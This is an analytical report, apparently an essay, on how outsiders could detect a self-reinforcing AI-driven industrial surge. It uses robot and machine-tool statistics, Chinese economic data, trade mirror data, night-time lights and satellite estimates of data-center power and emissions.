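Machine tools cut or shape metal into parts, including parts for other machine tools. Robots can load those machines, assemble the parts and help build more robots. Unlike data centers, machine tools and robots directly produce more factories, so statistics on them are the most direct public evidence of whether an industrial expansion is reinforcing itself.

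Machine-tool orders rose by more than 40% in both Japan and the United States in 2026, a pace that would double them in about two years. The number of industrial robots at work worldwide grew much more slowly, by 9% in 2025, and at that rate would take eight years to double.

### Where the one-year estimate comes from

In an appendix to their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could double in number once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it, and they use two methods.

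The first compares what factories own with what they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value added in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to match what they already had. This estimate divides the value of the buildings and equipment by value added, as the note's worked examples do, although the note prints the formula upside down.

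Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. The calculation leaves out human labour, which is roughly half the cost of making capital goods, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this. They also think that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The second route is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume it would be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

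They consider a doubling time of five months too short, because a robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. If a company normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, but the number of robots has to double in one, that charge rises tenfold. With a doubling time of two years, it rises only fivefold, and by then the robot has earned $480,000, nearly five times its price. This raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human thinking from the robot's price could then halve that estimate.

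Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the second route. They give the result as "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

### Testing the assumptions

The first route ignores compounding. New machines can start producing before the original stock has doubled, so capital that reproduces 48% of itself each year doubles in about 1.4 years instead of two. But the calculation also assumes that nobody consumes any of the output and that machines never wear out. A fuller version is

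g = s × m × 0.48 − d

where g is the growth rate of capital, s the share of value added that companies reinvest, m the factor by which AI raises productivity, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. The doubling time is 0.69 / g. The table shows it in years, with 10% of capital wearing out annually.

| Share reinvested | Productivity as now | Productivity doubled | Productivity quadrupled |
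|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | No growth | 7.5 | 2.4 |

If companies reinvested half of their value added, productivity would have to rise about 3.3-fold for capital to double in a year. If they reinvested 20%, which is close to the share Americans now leave unconsumed, replacing worn-out equipment would use up all of that investment at today's productivity. Consumption also slows growth sharply in Binder's more detailed model.

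Wear lengthens the doubling time most when growth is already slow. If machines running day and night wore out at 20% a year, the doubling time would rise only from 0.8 to 0.9 years with full reinvestment and doubled productivity, but from 4.9 to 17 years with half reinvested and productivity at its current level.

The price of a robot matters less than one might expect. *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, puts the market value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, or around $30,000 per robot. Grippers, safety fencing and programming can easily cost more than the robot itself. But at the humanoid prices Davidson and Hadshar quote, $30,000 to $150,000, the simple payback time is only 1.5 to 7.5 months.

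The $240,000 figure is much less certain. A robot that worked two shifts at an average human pace would replace $80,000 of labour a year and take 15 months to earn back $100,000, without allowing for new factories. If robots became plentiful, the price of manual work would fall, so each new robot would earn less than the one before.

A shortage of parts could also limit the production of profitable robots. If the makers of precision gears could raise output by only 25% a year, production of the robots that use those gears would take just over three years to double, however quickly each robot paid for itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect existing factories to switch to robot production at first, which would relieve some shortages. They also point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. Those are good precedents for a single product, but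 each could draw steel, chips and machinery from a much larger economy, which wouldn't be possible if every kind of capital had to double at once.

### Growth rates as doubling times

A series that keeps growing at a rate of g a year doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The next table gives the doubling times for the main series.

| Series | Period | Growth in a year | Doubling time | Usual lag |
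|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use, world | 2025 | 9% | 8.0 years | 9 months |
| Robots installed, world | 2025 | 11% | 6.6 years | 9 months |
| Robots installed, China | 2025 | 20% | 3.8 years | 9 months |
| Robots installed, United States | 2025 | 12% | 6.1 years | 6 to 9 months |
| Robots produced, China | 2025 | 28% | 2.8 years | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Machine-tool orders, Japan | January–October 2026 | 43% | 1.9 years | 11 days |
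| Machine-tool orders, United States | January–September 2026 | 45% | 1.9 years | About 6 weeks |
| Machine tools produced, Japan, by weight | April–June 2026 | 8% | 8.6 years | About 2 months |

The theoretical estimate is about a stock, which only the first row measures. Doubling the world's robots in one year would require installing more than five million, over eight times as many as in 2025. Even if installations doubled every year from 2026, the stock would grow by only about 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 55% in the third.

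Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper with experience, which would double the growth rate of the robot stock after the stock has doubled one to five times. In a surge, the doubling time should therefore keep shrinking. They wrote in 2025 that the most recent doubling had taken six years. At the latest growth rate, the next would take eight.

### Robots at work

IFR's annual count is the main source on robots. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had five million in use, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). IFR estimates the number in use by assuming that each robot works for 12 years. If companies ran robots around the clock and scrapped them sooner as a result, the estimate would be too high.

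China accounted for practically all of the growth. Its installations rose by 59,000 to 354,000. Worldwide installations also rose by about 59,000, from the 542,000 that Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025) reports for 2024. Elsewhere, increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. Japan and Germany together installed about 10,700 fewer robots than in 2024, and growth in the United States and India offset about half of that decline. Some of the worldwide increase was a recovery, because installations in 2024 were 2% below their 2022 peak. The 2025 total was only about 9% above that peak.

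China had 2,027,000 robots in use at the end of 2024, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025). If none of them had retired, the 2025 installations would have raised the stock by 17%. At that rate, the stock would double in a little over four years. That is the fastest growth of any large robot stock, but the doubling time is still much longer than a year.

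The breakdown by customer is more useful for detecting a surge. IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) reports that installations in the metal and machinery industry rose 44% to 78,700. This is the category closest to machines making machines, and at that rate its purchases would double in under two years. Car factories installed 38% more robots and electronics factories 16% more. One good year isn't much evidence, though, and IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5% to 10% a year until 2029. It forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7% a year.

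IFR's count is too slow to give an early warning. *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gave IFR's first figure for American installations in 2025, 38,000, in June 2026, and by September IFR had raised it to almost 38,500. On that schedule, a jump in American installations in January 2027 would first appear in IFR's figures in mid-2028.

China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes robot production monthly, usually within three weeks, though it combines January and February because of the Lunar New Year. Production grew 28% in 2025. The figures are useful for tracking growth but not for comparing levels. The bureau counted about 556,000 industrial robots made in China in 2024, more than IFR counted as installed worldwide that year. IFR's total includes robots that China exported, so the bureau must be using a much broader definition than IFR.

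The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, publishes North American robot orders every quarter. Orders can swing widely, and fell by about 30% in 2023 after a record 2022. Customs data come out monthly and cover most of the robot arms that American factories buy, because few companies make them in the United States. But customs offices spread robots over several codes. General-purpose robots come under 8479.50, robots for lifting and handling have had their own code (8428.70) since 2022, and welding robots usually count as welding machines. An analyst who followed only the first code could mistake a change of classification for a fall in imports.

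### Machine tools

Japan's machine-tool orders come out sooner than any of the robot figures. *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%* (RTTNews, 2026) reported October's preliminary total on 11 November. October orders were ¥204.4 billion, down from a record ¥223.2 billion in September, according to *Japan Machine Tool Orders Surge 65.4% in August* (Ferrer, 2026). The ten-month total of ¥1.87 trillion had already passed the ¥1.7 trillion that the trade publisher News Digest Publishing forecast for the whole year in *2026 Outlook* (2026).

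The rise in orders isn't due to higher prices, unlike most of the growth in Korean chip exports. The Bank of Japan's price index for machine tools was almost the same in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to *The Current Condition of the Japanese Machine Tool Industry* (2026) from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA), which collects the order data. But customers increasingly order handling equipment, inspection devices and software along with the machine, according to News Digest Publishing, so the value of orders can grow faster than the number of machines.

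Production has grown much more slowly than orders. In the second quarter, orders rose 45% from a year earlier, while sales rose 13% and the weight of machines produced rose 8%. The backlog passed ¥1 trillion in July, equal to about seven months of sales, up from a little over five a year before. Japanese factories produced 31% less machinery by weight in the first half of 2026 than in an average half of 2018, even though orders were setting records. The workforce was 2% smaller than a year earlier, so output per worker rose, but factories can achieve that without AI by using idle capacity.

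Much of the new demand comes from the AI build-out. Toyo Keizai's *＜5分でわかる工作機械トレンド＞9月は過去最高の受注額､｢年間2兆円達成｣に王手も浮上する｢AI過剰投資｣の懸念* describes a shift in demand from car factories towards data centers, chipmaking equipment, aerospace, shipbuilding and energy. Data centers add to demand indirectly, because manufacturers use machine tools to cut and bend metal for server cases and to shape parts for connectors.

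JMTBA breaks down domestic orders by industry. In the first seven months of 2026, orders rose 80% from makers of electrical machinery, 36% from the car industry and 17.5% from makers of industrial machinery. Orders from industrial-machinery makers matter most for self-reinforcing growth, and they rose the least of the three, although they were up 70% in July. Orders from aircraft, shipbuilding and other transport-equipment firms reached a record in May. JMTBA's *2026年5月分工作機械受注確報及び受注関連状況について* (2026) attributes the record to several large orders for civil aircraft parts, and probably to some defence investment.

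About three quarters of the orders come from abroad. China accounted for 27% of the total from January to July, and orders from China rose 56%. The foreign figures give the destination but not the customer's industry, so they don't show whether Chinese customers were making robots, phones or cars.

U.S. machine-tool orders reached a record $1.007 billion in September 2026, 101.7% more than a year earlier, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tool Orders Topped $1B in September* (2026). The total includes orders that exhibitors collected at IMTS, a large trade show held every two years, and there was no show in September 2025. The comparison therefore overstates underlying growth, although it matches the theoretical doubling time of one year. Growth in the first eight months was about 37%, which is still very fast.

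Some American machine-tool orders come indirectly from the data center build-out, because a new data center can lead to an order for turbines, whose makers then order machine tools. In October 2025, makers of engines, turbines and power transmission equipment placed their largest machine-tool orders since early 2023, and Industrial Supply Magazine's *October metalworking machinery orders surge 40 YoY* (2025) links this to data centers' need for electricity. The process would become self-reinforcing only if the new machine tools were used to make many more machine tools and robots.

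### Booms and slumps

Factories can postpone buying machine tools for years and then all buy at once, so orders swing far more than the factories' output. A single year of orders can therefore be misleading, as JMTBA's annual figures show.

| Year | Change in Japanese orders | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | +138% | 0.8 years |
| 2019 | −32% | None |
| 2020 | −27% | None |
| 2021 | +71% | 1.3 years |
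| 2025 | +8% | 9.0 years |

Orders in 2010 grew fast enough to double in ten months, but only because they had collapsed in the financial crisis. Comparing peaks is much safer. If orders in November and December 2026 match October's, the year's total will be about ¥2.28 trillion, which is 26% above the 2018 peak, or growth of less than 3% a year.

Carmakers cause many of these swings, in robots as well as machine tools. Brazil's car industry installed 212% more robots in 2025, most likely because Chinese manufacturers were building plants there. The total was still only about 2,100. Purchases also jump when electronics factories retool for a new product, and a government subsidy can bring purchases forward.

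Broader measures help separate a machine-tool boom from a general industrial expansion. Japan's core machinery orders, which cover many other kinds of equipment, rose 13.4% in the year to September 2026, according to RTTNews' *Japan Or Machinery Orders Sink 0.3% In September* (2026). German machinery orders rose only 5% in real terms over the first ten months and fell slightly in October, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *VDMA* (2026). SteelOrbis' *Japonya'da sanayi üretimi 2026'nın Ekim ayında aylık %1,6 düştü* (2026) reports that Japan's industrial production was 1.1% lower in October than a year earlier. The first months of a surge might look like this, with orders growing much faster than production, but so would an ordinary investment cycle combined with an AI boom.

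### What counts as a robot?

The international standard defines an industrial robot as a programmable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three axes of movement. IFR departs from the standard in some details and counts service robots separately. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, including 117,000 for transport and logistics (IFR's *Press Releases* (2026)). A mobile robot that carries parts between machines may therefore be missing from the five million, even if the factory depends on it.

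A count of units also treats a small arm that places phone components the same as a large one that lifts car bodies. If factories replaced every two old robots with a new one that did the work of five old ones, the number of robots would fall while the work they did more than doubled.

The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, roughly 2% of the number of industrial robots installed. If shipments doubled every year, they would take about five and a half years to reach 600,000. Humanoids could matter sooner if they turned out to be much more versatile than fixed arms, but they are still under pressure to prove their efficiency in real workplaces, according to Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026*.

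Even the number of robots shipped is uncertain. Omdia put the Chinese manufacturer Unitree's 2025 shipments at about 4,200, while Unitree said it had shipped more than 5,500 and built more than 6,500. Announced orders are weaker evidence than shipments, because an order may cover several years or depend on a successful trial.

Companies won't publish audited accounts for 2026 until 2027, so any earlier total for that year's humanoid robot sales is a company's statement, a target or an outside estimate. Auditors also check revenue more closely than unit counts. The best evidence would be repeat orders from factories that have already used humanoids for a year, since laboratories and universities buy them for research and a first factory order may only be a trial.

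Much automation needs no new robots. A modern chemical plant runs with very few people, using pumps, valves and control software, and hardly any of its equipment counts as a robot. In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI would direct human workers, so output could rise quickly while robot installations stayed flat. Better software could also let the five million existing robots do jobs that now need a person. Such a surge would appear in output per worker and machine running hours long before it appeared in the number of new robots.

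## What can be seen from outside a country?

China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, so an industrial surge could well start there. China's monthly figures on electricity and trade come out sooner than America's. But economists disagree about how accurate its growth figures are, and the government has stopped publishing hundreds of other data series. An observer abroad can check the official figures against electricity use, other countries' trade records and satellite images. These checks would probably reveal growth of 30% a year, but they are much less useful for distinguishing 5% growth from 8%.

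### What China publishes, and when

Most of the lags below come from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Regular Press Release Calendar of NBS in 2026*. The customs administration publishes the trade figures separately.

| Chinese figures | Usual lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing managers' index | None | Shows direction, not speed |
| Exports and imports | One to two weeks | Values rise with prices |
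| Producer prices | 9 to 14 days | Can rise without more production |
| Industrial output, energy production, investment | 15 to 19 days | No separate figure for January |
| GDP | 15 to 19 days after the quarter | Detailed split by type of spending only once a year |

The purchasing managers' index normally comes out on the last day of the month it describes. It is based on a survey asking managers whether orders and output have risen or fallen. A company that grew 1% gives the same answer as one that grew 30%, so the index could signal the start of a surge but not its size. The bureau also publishes prices of important industrial materials every ten days, and these might be the earliest sign of a shortage.

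The bureau combines its January and February figures, so a surge that began on 1 January 2026 would first have shown up in official production data on 16 March.

China publishes two main electricity figures. The National Bureau of Statistics' monthly generation figure covers only larger producers and leaves out most rooftop solar. The National Energy Administration's figure for electricity use covers the whole economy and separates industry from services and homes, which makes it better for detecting a surge.

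Mining, manufacturing, utilities and construction together produced 13.3 trillion yuan of China's 37.5 trillion yuan GDP in the third quarter of 2026, down from 13.4 trillion in the second quarter, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *NSDP/SDDS for the People's Republic of China*. These figures aren't adjusted for price changes or seasonal swings, so the small fall isn't evidence of a slump. But growth of 30% a year would normally have raised output by almost 7% over the quarter.

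Other series have disappeared. In August 2023 the bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment, which had reached 21.3% in June, and said it needed to improve the survey. It later published a new version of the series that leaves out students. According to Jennings in *China investors vexed as economic data slips into information black hole*, statistics offices at various levels of government had already dropped hundreds of series in recent years. *The problem with China's unreliable data* (2025) adds that researchers have lost access to some data, and that the economist Gao Shanwen, who had publicly doubted the growth figures, made no known public appearance for almost a year. The lack of criticism from economists inside China is therefore weak evidence that the figures are right.

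The production figures in the table are still published. A government that withdraws embarrassing numbers has less reason to withdraw evidence of a boom, though it might come to treat chip or robot output as a security matter.

### How accurate are the growth figures?

Officially, China's economy grew 5% in 2024. The research firm Rhodium Group put growth at 2.8%, while Goldman Sachs and Citigroup came close to the official figure, according to Fortune (2025). After ten years, an economy growing at 5% a year would be 63% larger, compared with 32% for one growing at 2.8%.

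Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve tested China's official growth figures in *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (2025). They used a dynamic factor model, a statistical method that finds the movement many series have in common, to estimate growth from industrial production, retail sales, property data, other countries' reported exports to China and other data. Their estimate of growth fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered by about as much, while official growth drifted smoothly down. Since early 2020 the two rates have moved closely together, and both were around 5% in late 2024.

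That is good evidence that officials have not been smoothing the figures lately, but weaker evidence against steady exaggeration, because the method takes its long-run trend from official GDP. If statisticians had added two percentage points to growth every year, the alternative measure would include them too.

Research on earlier years gives mixed evidence about the accuracy of China's official growth figures. The San Francisco Fed's *How Severe Is China's Slowdown?* describes a study by Chen and colleagues, who used tax records and local data that officials can't easily manipulate. They estimated that growth from 2010 to 2016 was 1.8 points lower than reported. An earlier comparison, which ended in 2012, found little sign that the figures were becoming less accurate. Michael Owyang and Hannah Shell, quoted in the St. Louis Fed's *Challenges in Measuring China's Economic Growth*, think the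 size and complexity of the economy explain the problems with the data better than deliberate falsification does.

An error of one or two percentage points would matter little in a fast surge, but smoothing the data could delay the surge's discovery. Suppose statisticians moved the reported growth rate only a third of the way towards the true rate each year. If true growth jumped from 5% to 20% and stayed there, they would report 10% in the first year, 13.3% in the second and 15.6% in the third. The sudden jump would look like a gradual acceleration to analysts.

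Chinese factory investment can also rise without AI. Barcelona and colleagues found that manufacturing investment grew by more than 2% of GDP between 2020 and 2024, while property investment fell. They attribute strong production mainly to exports and to government support for industries such as chips and electric cars.

### Electricity and freight as checks

Li Keqiang, who later became premier, told an American diplomat that he followed electricity, freight and bank lending instead of GDP. His remark became public in 2010 through a leaked cable, and analysts turned the three into an index:

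index growth = a × electricity growth + b × freight growth + c × loan growth

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. With weights of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, growth of 10% in electricity, 4% in freight and 8% in loans gives 7.8%. According to Fortune (2015), the consultancy Capital Economics used a similar measure to estimate growth of about 4.5% in the third quarter of 2015. The official figure was 6.9%. Julian Evans-Pritchard, an economist at the firm, thought the measure's trend was more informative than its level.

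Anyone looking for an industrial surge should probably drop loan data, since loans aren't physical. Rail freight data is also flawed, because coal makes up about half of China's rail freight. The freight figure therefore partly repeats the electricity figure, and it can fall when solar panels replace coal.

A simpler check compares industry's electricity use with its official output:

change in electricity per unit of output = (1 + electricity growth) / (1 + output growth) − 1

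If electricity use rises 6% and output rises 5%, electricity use per unit of output rises about 1%. That would be unremarkable, since China's electricity use also grew slightly faster than its economy between 2000 and 2011. But if electricity use rose 25% and official output rose only 5%, electricity use per unit would appear to rise 19%. Factories might be making more than the government reports, or a few industries that use a lot of electricity might have expanded. For example, smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so five million more tonnes would add about 70 terawatt-hours.

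Electricity figures are based on meter readings, which makes them harder to adjust than GDP. But they still come from the Chinese government, so a fully independent check needs data from another source.

### Mirror data

When a German company sells a machine tool to a Chinese factory, German customs officers record an export and Chinese ones record an import. The Chinese figure should be slightly higher, because importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value. The gap that remains is

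unexplained gap = recorded imports / (partner's recorded exports × (1 + f)) − 1

where f is the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the goods' value. If Germany records $1,000 million of exports, f is 6% and China records $800 million of imports, the gap is −25%.

Most gaps have ordinary causes. Besides re-exports, these include goods that leave in December and arrive in January, and goods that the two countries classify under different customs codes. A gap that stays the same for years is usually harmless, but a sudden change in the gap for one product deserves a closer look.

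Trading partners' figures can also test China's domestic statistics, because a fast-growing country tends to import more regardless of what its official statistics show. John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel compared 14 Chinese indicators with other countries' exports to China. Eight of them tracked the exports best, including electricity, rail freight, industrial production and retail sales. This supports Li's choice of electricity and freight, but not of loans.

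The most useful foreign figures for detecting a surge would be for equipment, such as Chinese customers' orders for Japanese machine tools. But China makes most of its own robots and machine tools. If it built its new factories with domestic machines, the evidence abroad would instead be in exports of Australian iron ore and Chilean copper.

### Night-time lights

Satellites have recorded the Earth's lights digitally since 1992. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2012), the economists Vernon Henderson, Adam Storeygard and David Weil used these records to improve estimates of growth. People use more light as they earn and consume more. A satellite's errors are unrelated to those of a statistics office, so averaging the two sources should cancel some of the error in each.

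Henderson, Storeygard and Weil compared lights with GDP in 188 countries. When a country's lights grew by an extra 1%, its measured GDP grew by about an extra 0.3%. Their combined estimate is

best estimate = w × official growth + (1 − w) × growth predicted from lights

For countries with poor statistics, the best estimate of GDP growth is roughly the average of the official figure and the growth predicted from night-time lights. If lights grew 20%, the predicted GDP growth would be 6%. If the official figure were 10%, the best estimate would be about 8%.

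Studies using lights to check China's official growth figures have reached contradictory conclusions. A 2016 study by Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, cited by the San Francisco Fed, found that official growth was exceptionally high relative to growth in lights. A year later, *Is Chinese Growth Overstated?* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) found no sign of exaggeration. It used lights to decide how much weight to give other indicators, rather than reading growth from the lights directly. Lights can't settle a dispute over one or two percentage points of growth if the result depends this much on the method.

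Night-time lights can also be a poor guide to automated production, because robots don't need lamps. A factory that replaced its night shift with machines could double its output and become darker.

### What satellite images show

Optical satellites can photograph the ground only in daylight and where clouds don't block the view. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites cover most land every five days, and their images are free for anyone to use. Each pixel is 10 metres wide, which is enough to show when a site was cleared or a large roof was finished. Commercial images with 30-centimetre pixels show individual fans on cooling equipment.

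Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Steel structures reflect strongly, and a series of radar images can show a building going up but little of what happens inside it.

Thermal sensors are good at finding furnaces. Data centers also give off heat, because they turn nearly all their electricity into it, but this heat is harder to detect from space. The thermal pixels of America's Landsat satellites are about 100 metres wide. If cooling equipment covering 20 by 20 metres is 30°C warmer than its surroundings, it fills 4% of a pixel and raises the pixel's average by only about 1.2°C. Drones can take much sharper thermal images, but someone has to fly them near the site.

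Large data centers are easy to recognise in optical images because they have cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and usually a substation. A robot factory has no such distinctive features and could look like a warehouse. Images would show its size, its lorries and its car park. If the car park stayed empty while lorries kept arriving, the factory might be automated, although its workers could also be travelling by bus.

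Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of what outsiders can learn about a Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025. A satellite image from that June showed a coloured smear on the cooling fans, which suggested they were running. The satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different position in each colour. Later images showed water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside a second building. Epoch AI estimates that the site's capacity for computing equipment grew from 42 megawatts in June 2025 to 170 megawatts in August 2026.

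Some of the evidence came from sources other than images. A local government notice showed that another building had passed a completion check in September, and the estimates of computing capacity rely on reports about which chips Huawei uses and how full its racks are. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

Running at full power all year, the 170-megawatt site at Horinger would use about 1.5 terawatt-hours. China used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2025, so nobody could have found Horinger in the national electricity figures. Images are far better than statistics for following a single site, although they are far worse for adding up thousands of factories.

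### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Every watt a computer uses becomes heat that the building has to remove, so cooling capacity is a guide to power. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in an image, measures their fans and estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

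total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for others.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow given in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts. If the overhead were 1.1, the computers could draw about 191 megawatts and the whole building about 230.

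Few estimates are that close. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be double or half the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure, but this range probably understates the error because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. Its further analysis suggests that estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, there would be an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 megawatts.

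A single site's growth is easier to estimate than its level. If the model overestimates a particular kind of cooling tower by 20%, it does so both before and after an expansion, so the percentage increase is still right.

Misidentifying equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outside fans, so the model doesn't cover them. Permits and chip counts help catch such errors. For each building at Abilene, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

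In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Some of the database's growth therefore comes from finding sites that already existed, not from new capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centers by satellite but sells its model privately. Outsiders therefore can't check one count against the other.

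### Measuring a power plant's exhaust from orbit

Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, and exhaust can show whether its power plant is running. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, gets electricity from gas turbines about 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which NASA's TEMPO instrument measures over the United States every hour during daylight.

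*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) compared April to July 2025, before the turbines started, with the same months of 2026. Average nitrogen dioxide within 10 kilometres of the plant rose by 50%. Winds were only about 15% weaker, and an older gas plant nearby emitted little in either period, so neither explains the increase.

To estimate how much the turbines emitted, Gauld and colleagues had to find a faint plume in images whose pixels measure 2 by 4.5 kilometres. They rotated the cloud-free images so that the wind blew in the same direction in each, averaged them over two weeks and subtracted the pollution that was there before the turbines arrived. Then they calculated

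emissions = nitrogen dioxide summed across the plume × wind speed × 1.38

where 1.38 converts nitrogen dioxide to all nitrogen oxides. They tried the method on seven power plants that have sensors in their chimneys. The satellite estimates rose and fell with the sensor readings (the correlation was 0.77) but were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they multiplied the Colossus 2 estimates by 1.78.

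The plume first appeared in December 2025, at 530 kilograms an hour (standard error 220). After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour (standard error 165), about 19 times the 47 kilograms an hour expected under the permit for 41 permanent turbines. But the plant was still relying on temporary turbines, and in late July only 14 of the 69 on site had the catalytic equipment that the permit requires for the permanent ones.

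This method would not have detected the plant at an emission rate of 47 kilograms an hour. A gigawatt from low-emission plants can therefore be harder to detect than 100 megawatts from high-emission ones, so emissions are a poor measure of total generation.

Converting a plume into megawatts is also uncertain. Gauld and colleagues estimate that turbines without the catalytic equipment emit 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, so a similar plant emitting 435 kilograms an hour would be producing about 470 megawatts. But they calculated that rate by dividing emissions by installed capacity, which assumes every turbine ran at full power. If the Southaven turbines averaged half power, the true rate would be 1.86 grams, and 435 kilograms an hour would mean only about 235 megawatts.

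TEMPO doesn't cover China, but South Korea's GEMS instrument makes similar measurements over much of Asia, and other satellites cover the whole world daily. A bigger obstacle is that most Chinese data centers take their power from the grid, so the pollution they cause comes from power stations that also serve other customers.

### How small a site can outsiders find?

The largest data centers are easy to spot. The Abilene site needs a plot bigger than 450 football pitches, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a site can be and still be detected. Their focus is on verifying international agreements on AI, but the same limits apply to anyone estimating a country's computing capacity.

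| Power | Appearance from above | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts or more | Large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building | Reliable |
| About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Difficult |
| About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Not feasible |

A 10-megawatt data center can fit into about 2,000 square metres. An array of cooling towers beside a building that small stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1-megawatt data center has no cooling towers.

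Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit is based on a single open study. In that study, image-recognition software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test included only four small sites, so the real limit could be lower, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Small sites matter because there are so many. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

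Even when outsiders find a data center, they may not be able to tell whether it runs AI. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centers from public sources. They examined 451 records of possible AI sites and found enough site-specific evidence to confirm only 181. They sensibly treat the rest as unresolved, because a company that publishes nothing may still own thousands of AI chips. A map of confirmed AI sites therefore partly reflects where companies and governments disclose the most. In the inventory, the United States has 67% of identified AI capacity in 2024, but its true share could be lower.

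Chip sales can help outsiders identify who owns advanced AI chips, but not which buildings house them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million such chips to their owners. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for data centers, because so few companies make the chips. Tracking sales wouldn't work as well for an industrial surge, since thousands of companies make motors, castings and machine tools.

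No image shows what a data center computes. Its fans would turn in much the same way whether it was training a model, answering customers' questions or directing robots in a distant factory. Scher and Thiergart think that even measuring the chips' power consumption would probably not be enough to identify what they are computing. Inspectors inside the building could learn much more, but they would need the country's permission to enter.

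## How can a surge be told from an investment boom, and how long does that take?

A large rise in growth can show up in monthly data within a year. Finding out whether an industrial surge caused it takes longer, perhaps three years from the first machine orders, because a surge and an investment boom look much the same until the new factories open.

### How long a change takes to show

Suppose a monthly series has grown at a steady, known rate for years, with random errors that typically put each month's figure 2% above or below the trend. Growth then rises by 1 percentage point a month, or about 13% a year. After five months the series is 5% above its old trend, which is more than twice the typical error, so the change is starting to stand out.

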